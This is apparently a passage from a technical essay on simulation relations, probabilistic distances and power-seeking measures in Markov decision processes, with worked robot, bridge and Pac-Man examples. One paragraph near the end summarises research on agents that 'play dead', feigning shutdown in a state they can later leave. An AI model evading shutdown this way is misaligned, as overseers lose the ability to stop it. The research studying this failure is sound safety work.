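They also describe two processes that differ more subtly. We can think of them as machines that each enter one of two modes with equal probability. On both machines, button b leads to d in one mode and f in the other, and button c leads to e in one mode and g in the other. The machines differ only in whether c leads to e or g in the mode where b leads to d.

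| | First mode | Second mode |
|---|---|---|
| First machine | b leads to d, c to e | b leads to f, c to g |
| Second machine | b leads to d, c to g | b leads to f, c to e |

Each button on its own has the same results with the same probabilities on both machines. The test offers a choice of two bets after the machine has entered its mode, and a coin toss then selects the button. The first bet wins if b leads to d or c leads to e, and the second wins if b leads to f or c leads to g. On the first machine, one bet is certain to win in each mode, while on the second, each bet wins half the time in either mode.

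Tests that can only succeed or fail are enough for these comparisons, although yes-or-no goals weren't enough to compare sets of lotteries. Deng and colleagues reported in 2011 that, for processes with finitely many states and transitions, using non-negative rewards of different sizes adds nothing. This is because tests can include chance. If room B is worth 0.5 to someone, a test can succeed with probability 0.5 when the robot reaches B.

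Simulation can also be justified in terms of label sequences. Segala showed that forward simulation is the coarsest relation that implies containment of the distributions over these sequences and still holds when both processes are placed inside the same larger system. Containment alone can fail in the larger system, as it does when the owner's call is added to the model. This is a reason to prefer simulation when we don't know what surroundings an agent will face. These results use named visible actions where we use labels, and they let a process take extra hidden steps when matching a move. With discounting, every extra step reduces the value of later rewards, so an MDP version has to match moves one for one.

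### The cost of checking

Containment of label distributions is much harder to check than simulation. Fijalkow, Kiefer and Shirmohammadi (2015), in *Trace Refinement in Labelled Markov Decision Processes*, ask whether, for every policy in one MDP, some policy in a second MDP gives every sequence of labels the same probability. They prove that no algorithm can answer this question in all cases, even if the first MDP offers no choices. If the second MDP offers no choices, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. One difficulty is that the imitating policy may need unlimited memory of the past.

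Linear programming can check directly whether t is at least as good as s for every goal based on labels, at a fixed discount rate. For each policy from s without memory or randomness, a linear program tests whether an agent in t can make the same expected discounted visits to each label. But there may be too many policies to check, as a robot with two actions in each of 30 states has more than a billion.

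Simulation can be checked one step at a time. The usual method starts with all pairs of states that have the same label and repeatedly deletes the pairs that fail the matching condition. A system with n states has at most n² pairs, so the process must end. Zhang and colleagues report that the best algorithms for systems without chance take time proportional to mn, where m is the number of moves.

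With random effects, finding a weight function becomes a maximum-flow problem. Probability flows from the first distribution to the second through the permitted pairs, and the distributions match if all of it can get through. Zhang and colleagues reuse each flow calculation in the next round. For systems without choices, this cuts the time from the order of n⁷/log n to m²n, where n is the number of states and m is the number of transitions. With 1,000 states and 5,000 transitions, that is a drop from about 10²⁰ operations to 2.5 × 10¹⁰, ignoring constants.

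The bound of m²n also applies to systems with choices if each reply must be a single action, where m is now the total number of possible results across all actions. If the agent may randomise, there are infinitely many possible replies, but linear programs can handle them all at once, and the total time is still polynomial.

### When a second agent acts

An extra move may be a disadvantage if someone else controls it. Suppose a robot in a hall can go through the left door to the garden or the right door to the cellar. A second hall has the same doors, but a guard can bolt the left one, which sends the robot to the cellar instead. The two halls are equivalent if we count every outcome the robot and the guard can bring about together. But the robot can guarantee reaching the garden only from the first hall.

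Alur and colleagues introduced alternating simulation for cases like this, without chance, and Zhang and Pang (2010), in *On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations*, extended it to random effects. For t to simulate s on behalf of the first agent, the two states must have the same label, and the first agent must be able to match anything it could do at s, however the second agent responds. More precisely:

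- for every random mix of the first agent's actions at s, there must be a mix of its actions at t such that
- for every mix of the second agent's actions at t, some mix of the second agent's actions at s makes the distributions match.

The second condition reverses the direction of matching, so extra choices for the second agent count against t. The hall without the bolt simulates the hall with it, because the guard in the hall with the bolt could leave the door alone. The reverse fails, because that guard can prevent the robot from matching a guaranteed trip to the garden.

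The relation preserves what the first agent can enforce. In an example from Zhang and Pang's 2011 paper, if the agent can ensure from s, with probability at least 1/2, that it reaches a certain kind of state within five steps, it can do the same from any state that simulates s on its behalf. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the relation.

Oberman's result about advisers fits this pattern. If the state includes the adviser's influence and the label records the person's last task, the state with influence 0.2 simulates the state with influence 0.5 on the person's behalf. This is because the person can intend the same thing in both states, and the stronger adviser can imitate the weaker one, as in the proof of Oberman's lemma.

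The proof about optimal values also carries over. At each step, we take the worst case over the second agent's actions before choosing the first agent's best action. If t simulates s on a person's behalf, the person's guaranteed value is at least as high in t as in s for every goal based on labels.

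## Small differences in probability

Relabelling and the simulation preorder both require probabilities to match exactly, which they rarely do in real models. Tracol, Desharnais and Zhioua (2011) argue in *Computing Distances between Probabilistic Automata* that a slight difference between two processes should not count the same as a large one, because the probabilities are often only estimates.

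### Ghosts that move at random

Relabelling is especially sensitive to small differences in probability because it moves probabilities between states without changing them. In an online discussion of the power-seeking theorems, a commenter gave the example of a Pac-Man game in which at least one ghost always moves at random. The "game over" screen shows everything's final position, so different endings are different states. Running into a ghost immediately leads to one particular ending for certain, but a player who survives can't be certain of any particular ending, because the ghosts' final positions are partly random. No relabelling can turn a probability of 1 into several smaller ones, so the survivor's options contain no copy of the dying player's single option, and the theorems don't apply.

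The commenter thought the condition was usually hard or impossible to satisfy in environments with randomness, even toy ones. In the commenter's view, the published claim about Pac-Man avoids this problem only because the ghosts in the real game move predictably except when they can't kill the player.

Turner and colleagues concede in their paper that the symmetries needed for their results at every discount rate are hard to satisfy, and that "irregular stochasticity" can also break the match their long-run theorem needs. They leave "almost similar" sets to future work. In the online discussion, Turner replied that the theorems should almost hold in environments that almost have the right symmetries. He gave a quick sketch of the reasoning, which was that if rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, a small change in the available visit distributions should only slightly change how likely an action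 is to be optimal.

A small example supports this reply for averages but not for counts of permuted goals. Suppose the player can die at once or survive and aim for one of three later endings, and the four endings have independent uniform rewards. If the player always gets the ending they aim for, dying at once is best 25% of the time. If the ghosts send the player to each of the other two later endings 0.05% of the time, that figure rises only to about 25.04%.

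Suppose a goal gives reward 1 to every ending except one. Its orbit has four members, one for each ending that could be the bad one. Without noise, surviving is better for one member and ties with dying at once for the other three. With noise, dying at once is better for those three, because a survivor always has a 0.05% chance of the bad ending. Surviving is then better for one member and worse for three. The theorems' claim covers every orbit, so even an arbitrarily small amount of noise makes it false here.

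### Mixing as a repair

Letting the agent randomise between actions removes some mismatches, but not the one in this example. A robot at an old bridge can only cross it, which leads to room A with probability 0.89 and otherwise to a pit. A robot at a new bridge can only cross that one, which leads to room B with probability 0.90 and otherwise to the same pit. The robot can't leave either room or the pit. No relabelling turns 0.89 and 0.11 into 0.90 and 0.10, and randomising doesn't help because the robot has only one action at each bridge.

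If the robot at the new bridge can also jump into the pit, it can randomize between crossing and jumping. If it crosses with probability 0.89/0.90, or about 98.9%, and jumps otherwise, it reaches B with probability 0.89 and the pit with probability 0.11. This is the old bridge's lottery with A and B swapped.

The table shows the best chance of achieving three goals.

| Goal | Old bridge | New bridge | New bridge with jump |
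|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pit | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1 |

Without the jump, the old bridge is better for two of the three goals, though by only 0.01 for one of them. With the jump, the new bridge is better for two.

This works for POWER in general. Turner and colleagues' argument from pairs of relabelled goals uses the option sets only once, to show that s does at least as well under the relabelled goal as s′ does under the original. A mixture is never better than its best part, so it is enough for the hull of F(s) to contain a copy of F(s′), and the rest of the proof stays the same. The mixing weights may differ between discount rates. If rewards are independent and uniform, the new bridge with the jump has a POWER of 0.65 and the old bridge has a POWER of 0.5.

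Taking convex hulls doesn't help with the random ghosts. A mixture of lotteries gives an outcome for certain only if every lottery in the mixture does, so a survivor can't make an ending certain by randomising.

For cases like that, we can make Turner's reply precise by allowing a margin of error. As before, P(s, R) is the POWER of s under the reward function R, and φ only swaps pairs of states. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the match is good enough that P(s, φR) ≥ P(s′, R) − η for every R. If R favours s′ by more than 2η, then

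P(s, φR) ≥ P(s′, R) − η > P(s, R) + η ≥ P(s′, φR),

so φR favours s. The last step applies the assumption to φR, which φ turns back into R. In every orbit, the goals that favour s′ by more than 2η therefore can't outnumber those that favour s. The same argument applies to the choice between dying and surviving. There η is 0.001, and the three goals that favoured dying at once did so by only 0.0005, so they no longer count.

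### A distance instead of a yes or no

Simulation also has a version that allows for errors. A directed distance d(s, t) is a number that measures how far t falls short of matching s. De Alfaro, Majumdar and colleagues (2008), in *Game Refinement Relations and Metrics*, define one for MDPs by replacing each yes-or-no condition in the definition of simulation with a number:

d(s, t) = max{ ℓ(s, t), maxₓ min_y T(μₓ, ν_y) }.

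Here ℓ(s, t) is 0 if the two states have the same label and 1 if they don't. The challenger picks an action or random mix x at s, which gives the distribution μₓ over next states. The matcher replies with y at t, which gives ν_y. T is the cost of the cheapest way to pair up the two distributions:

T(μ, ν) = min Σ w(u, v) d(u, v),

where the weights w must have μ as their row sums and ν as their column sums. In ordinary simulation, a pair of states may have a positive weight only if the second simulates the first. Now every pair may have one, but a bad match costs more.

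The distance d appears on both sides of the formula, so we define it as the smallest d that satisfies the formula. We compute it by starting with d = 0 for every pair and applying the formula repeatedly. The values rise towards the solution, which is between 0 and 1 for each pair.

Suppose rooms A and B have the same label, the pit has another, and the two bridges share a third. Without the jump, the bridges are 0.01 apart in both directions, because pairing their lotteries leaves 1% of the probability mismatched. With the jump, a robot at the new bridge can match every option at the old one exactly, so the distance in that direction is 0. The distance in the other direction is 0.89, because a robot at the old bridge can match a deliberate jump with only an 11% chance of the pit.

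The distance is 0 exactly when t simulates s. It also obeys the triangle inequality, so if u nearly matches t and t nearly matches s, then u falls short of s by at most the sum of the two distances.

### What the distance guarantees

De Alfaro and colleagues prove that d(s, t) equals the largest amount by which a goal's value at s exceeds its value at t, across a broad class of goals. These goals are the positive formulas of the quantitative μ-calculus, a language for describing objectives with values between 0 and 1. The formulas start from labels and can take the higher or lower of two values, shift a value by a constant, or take the best expected value one step ahead. They can also refer to themselves, so they can express the highest probability of ever reaching a set of states or of staying in it forever.

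Some of these goals reward keeping a choice open. The robot must choose between rooms B and C before entering the corridor if it starts in the early state, but can choose after entering if it starts in the late state. One formula scores a state by the lower of two numbers, the best chance of reaching B next and the best chance of reaching C next, and then takes the best expected score after one step. This value is 1 from the late state and 0 from the early state, so the early state falls short of matching the late one by a distance of 1. But the two states are equally good for every fixed reward function based on labels, so the distance can overstate what an agent with a fixed goal would lose.

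It never understates that loss. For rewards that depend only on labels and lie between 0 and 1, Chatterjee, de Alfaro and colleagues (2008), in *Algorithms for Game Metrics*, prove that

(1 − γ)(V*(s) − V*(t)) ≤ d(s, t).

The factor 1 − γ turns a discounted total into an average per step. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. If the difference in value between any two states is at most their distance when n steps remain, then pairing up the next states to minimize the average distance between them shows that the same holds when n + 1 steps remain. Letting γ approach 1 gives the same bound for long-run average reward. For example, a robot rewarded for being in either room has a 0.89 chance of reaching one from the old bridge and a 0.90 chance from the new one, so its long-run average reward differs by 0.01, which equals the distance without the jump.

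Chatterjee and colleagues also make the calculation more efficient. One application of the formula to an MDP takes polynomial time, because linear programming can find the best reply and the best pairing together. The earlier method took exponential time. Their algorithm for the full distance needs only polynomial memory, though it may still take exponential time.

### A graded dominance axiom

We can now state a version of the dominance axiom that still has force when one state only nearly matches another:

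power(s) − power(t) ≤ c · d(s, t).

The state t may have less power than s, but by at most a constant c times its distance from simulating s. If t simulates s, this distance is 0 and the condition becomes the weak form of the axiom.

The constant c must be fixed in advance for all environments. In any single finite MDP, a measure that satisfies the weak form also satisfies the graded form if c is large enough, so the graded form would be no stronger than the weak one if c could be chosen afterwards. POWER satisfies the graded form with c = 1 if it averages over label-based goals with rewards between 0 and 1. The average optimal value satisfies it with c = 1/(1 − γ).

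The graded axiom excludes some measures that the weak form allows, such as the number of outcomes an agent can reach with positive probability. Adding a one-in-a-billion chance of a third room to a coin toss between two rooms raises this number from 2 to 3, although the original coin toss falls short of the new one by only a billionth. No reasonable c allows such a large increase for such a small shortfall. POWER, by contrast, changes by at most a billionth.

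### Errors that build up

The graded axiom is less compelling when a small difference recurs at every step. Suppose one robot can stay in a garden forever. Another robot is in a garden with the same label, but at each step it stays with probability 0.999 and otherwise leaves permanently. The table shows the expected discounted visits to the garden.

| γ | Stays forever | Stays with probability 0.999 | Loss |
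|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 91 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 909 | 91% |

The second robot is certain to lose the garden eventually, so it is at distance 1 from matching the first. The distance is still 1 if the leak is one in a billion. The graded axiom then allows the two states to differ by the full constant c, even for an agent with γ = 0.9 that loses less than 1%.

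*Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) studies such jumps in processes without choices, using the two-way distance that corresponds to bisimulation. One of its examples has the same structure as the two gardens, and the distance jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as there is any leak. Another example compares tossing a fair coin forever with tossing a very slightly biased one. The distance again jumps to 1, because a mismatch is certain to occur eventually. But the same distance can go with very different losses. The leak reduces the long-run share of time in the garden from 1 to 0, while the biased coin changes the long-run share of tails only by the size of the bias.

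Errors do less damage when the process ends. Suppose each person stops at the first tails, and the second coin shows tails with probability 0.5 + ε. We can pair the tosses so that both coins show tails with probability 0.5, both show heads with probability 0.5 − ε, and they differ with probability ε. The chance of a mismatch before both people stop is then ε/(0.5 + ε), which is at most 2ε. Fatmi and colleagues call two states robustly bisimilar if we can pair their moves so that both processes are certain to arrive at the same state without a mismatch on the way. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) proves that the distance between bisimilar states stays small under small changes in probabilities exactly when the states are robustly bisimilar. The paper also extends the result to states that are not bisimilar and gives a polynomial-time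 test for all pairs.

A small change in probability can make the distance jump up but not down. So if two states are far apart in an estimated model, they will also be far apart in any sufficiently accurate model. But if they are close together in the estimated model, we still need the test before relying on the result.

For a known discount rate, we can also change the distance so that errors count for less the later they occur. Multiplying the one-step cost by γ isn't enough if we keep the maximum in the formula. In a counterexample from Chatterjee and colleagues, one state gives a reward of 2.1 now and 8 per step afterwards, and another gives 2 now and 5 afterwards. At γ = 0.9 the modified distance is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, but the difference in value per step is 2.71, because the gap in the first reward also counts. Their solution is to add the two terms:

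D(s, t) = ℓ(s, t) + γ maxₓ min_y T(μₓ, ν_y),

where T now uses D as the cost of a pair. By the same induction as before, V*(s) − V*(t) is at most D(s, t) for label-based rewards between 0 and 1. For the two gardens D equals the actual loss, which is about 0.09 visits at γ = 0.9 and 9,091 at γ = 0.9999. A graded axiom based on D is informative at both discount rates, but the distance has to be recalculated for each.

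Tracol and colleagues take a different approach and don't let errors build up at all. In their ε-simulation, the matcher may leave up to ε of the probability unmatched at every step. The smallest ε that works is a distance, which they can compute in polynomial time. For the two gardens it is 0.001 at every discount rate. This number is easy to estimate and interpret, but the loss it allows depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An imitator keeps up at each step with probability at least 1 − ε, and a failure at step n costs at most γⁿ/(1 − γ). Adding up the possible failures gives a total loss of at most

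γε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε))).

The leaky garden reaches this limit exactly. A graded axiom about average reward per step would need a constant of about γ/(1 − γ) to cover every small ε. This expression equals 9 at γ = 0.9 and 9,999 at γ = 0.9999.

Reinforcement learning has a similar result, called the simulation lemma, which bounds the error in predicted value when a model's probabilities and rewards are slightly wrong. (The name refers to simulating an environment, not to the simulation preorder.) *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) improves this to the tightest possible bound, which grows less than proportionally with the error in the probabilities. This matters for patient agents, because with ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9999, a proportional bound such as Oberman's ε/(1 − γ)² would allow a loss of 100,000, ten times the highest possible total.

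Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, encounter a related problem when they ask whether an AI agent that shuts down in testing will also do so in a slightly different environment. Suppose every policy within some margin of optimal shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in any sufficiently similar MDP, every policy within half that margin shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps, unless the agent "plays dead" by going to a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. Such a state can be arbitrarily close to real shutdown under their bisimulation metric, so an arbitrarily small change to the environment can produce an agent that plays dead and never shuts down.

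### When two players move at once

Requiring distributions to match is too strict when two players choose their moves simultaneously, even without noise. Suppose a robot in one hall has no choice, and a guard can set the robot's chance of reaching the garden anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Otherwise the robot goes to the cellar. In a second hall, the robot chooses a door and the guard chooses a lever at the same time. The table shows the chance of reaching the garden.

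| | First lever | Second lever |
|---|---|---|
| Left door | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Right door | 0.1 | 0.5 |

In the second hall, a robot that wants the garden is guaranteed at least a 0.5 chance of reaching it if it takes the left door, and one that wants the cellar is guaranteed the same if it takes the right door. The first hall guarantees only 0.4 for either goal, so the second is better whatever the robot wants. But the second hall doesn't match the first. However the robot mixes its doors in the second hall, the guard's two levers produce chances 0.4 apart. The guard in the first hall can't reproduce both, because the chances there span a range only 0.2 wide.

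The trouble is that matching distributions requires one choice of door that works for every goal at once. De Alfaro and colleagues instead fix the goal first and then compare what the player can guarantee:

d(s, t) = max{ ℓ(s, t), maxₖ (G(k, s) − G(k, t)) }.

Here k assigns a value to each possible next state, and G(k, s) is the highest expected value of k that the player can guarantee after one step from s. The difference k(u) − k(v) may not exceed the distance d(u, v). Under this definition, the second hall matches the first perfectly.

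De Alfaro and colleagues show by a minimax argument that in an MDP, choosing k before or after the moves gives the same distance. The same is true of games in which the players take turns. In games with simultaneous moves, the distance based on matching distributions, where k is chosen after the moves, is never smaller than the distance with k chosen first and is sometimes larger. Zhang and Pang's alternating simulation matches distributions, so it can miss correct rankings in these games. The theorem that the distance equals the largest shortfall over μ-calculus goals holds in these games only if k is chosen first.
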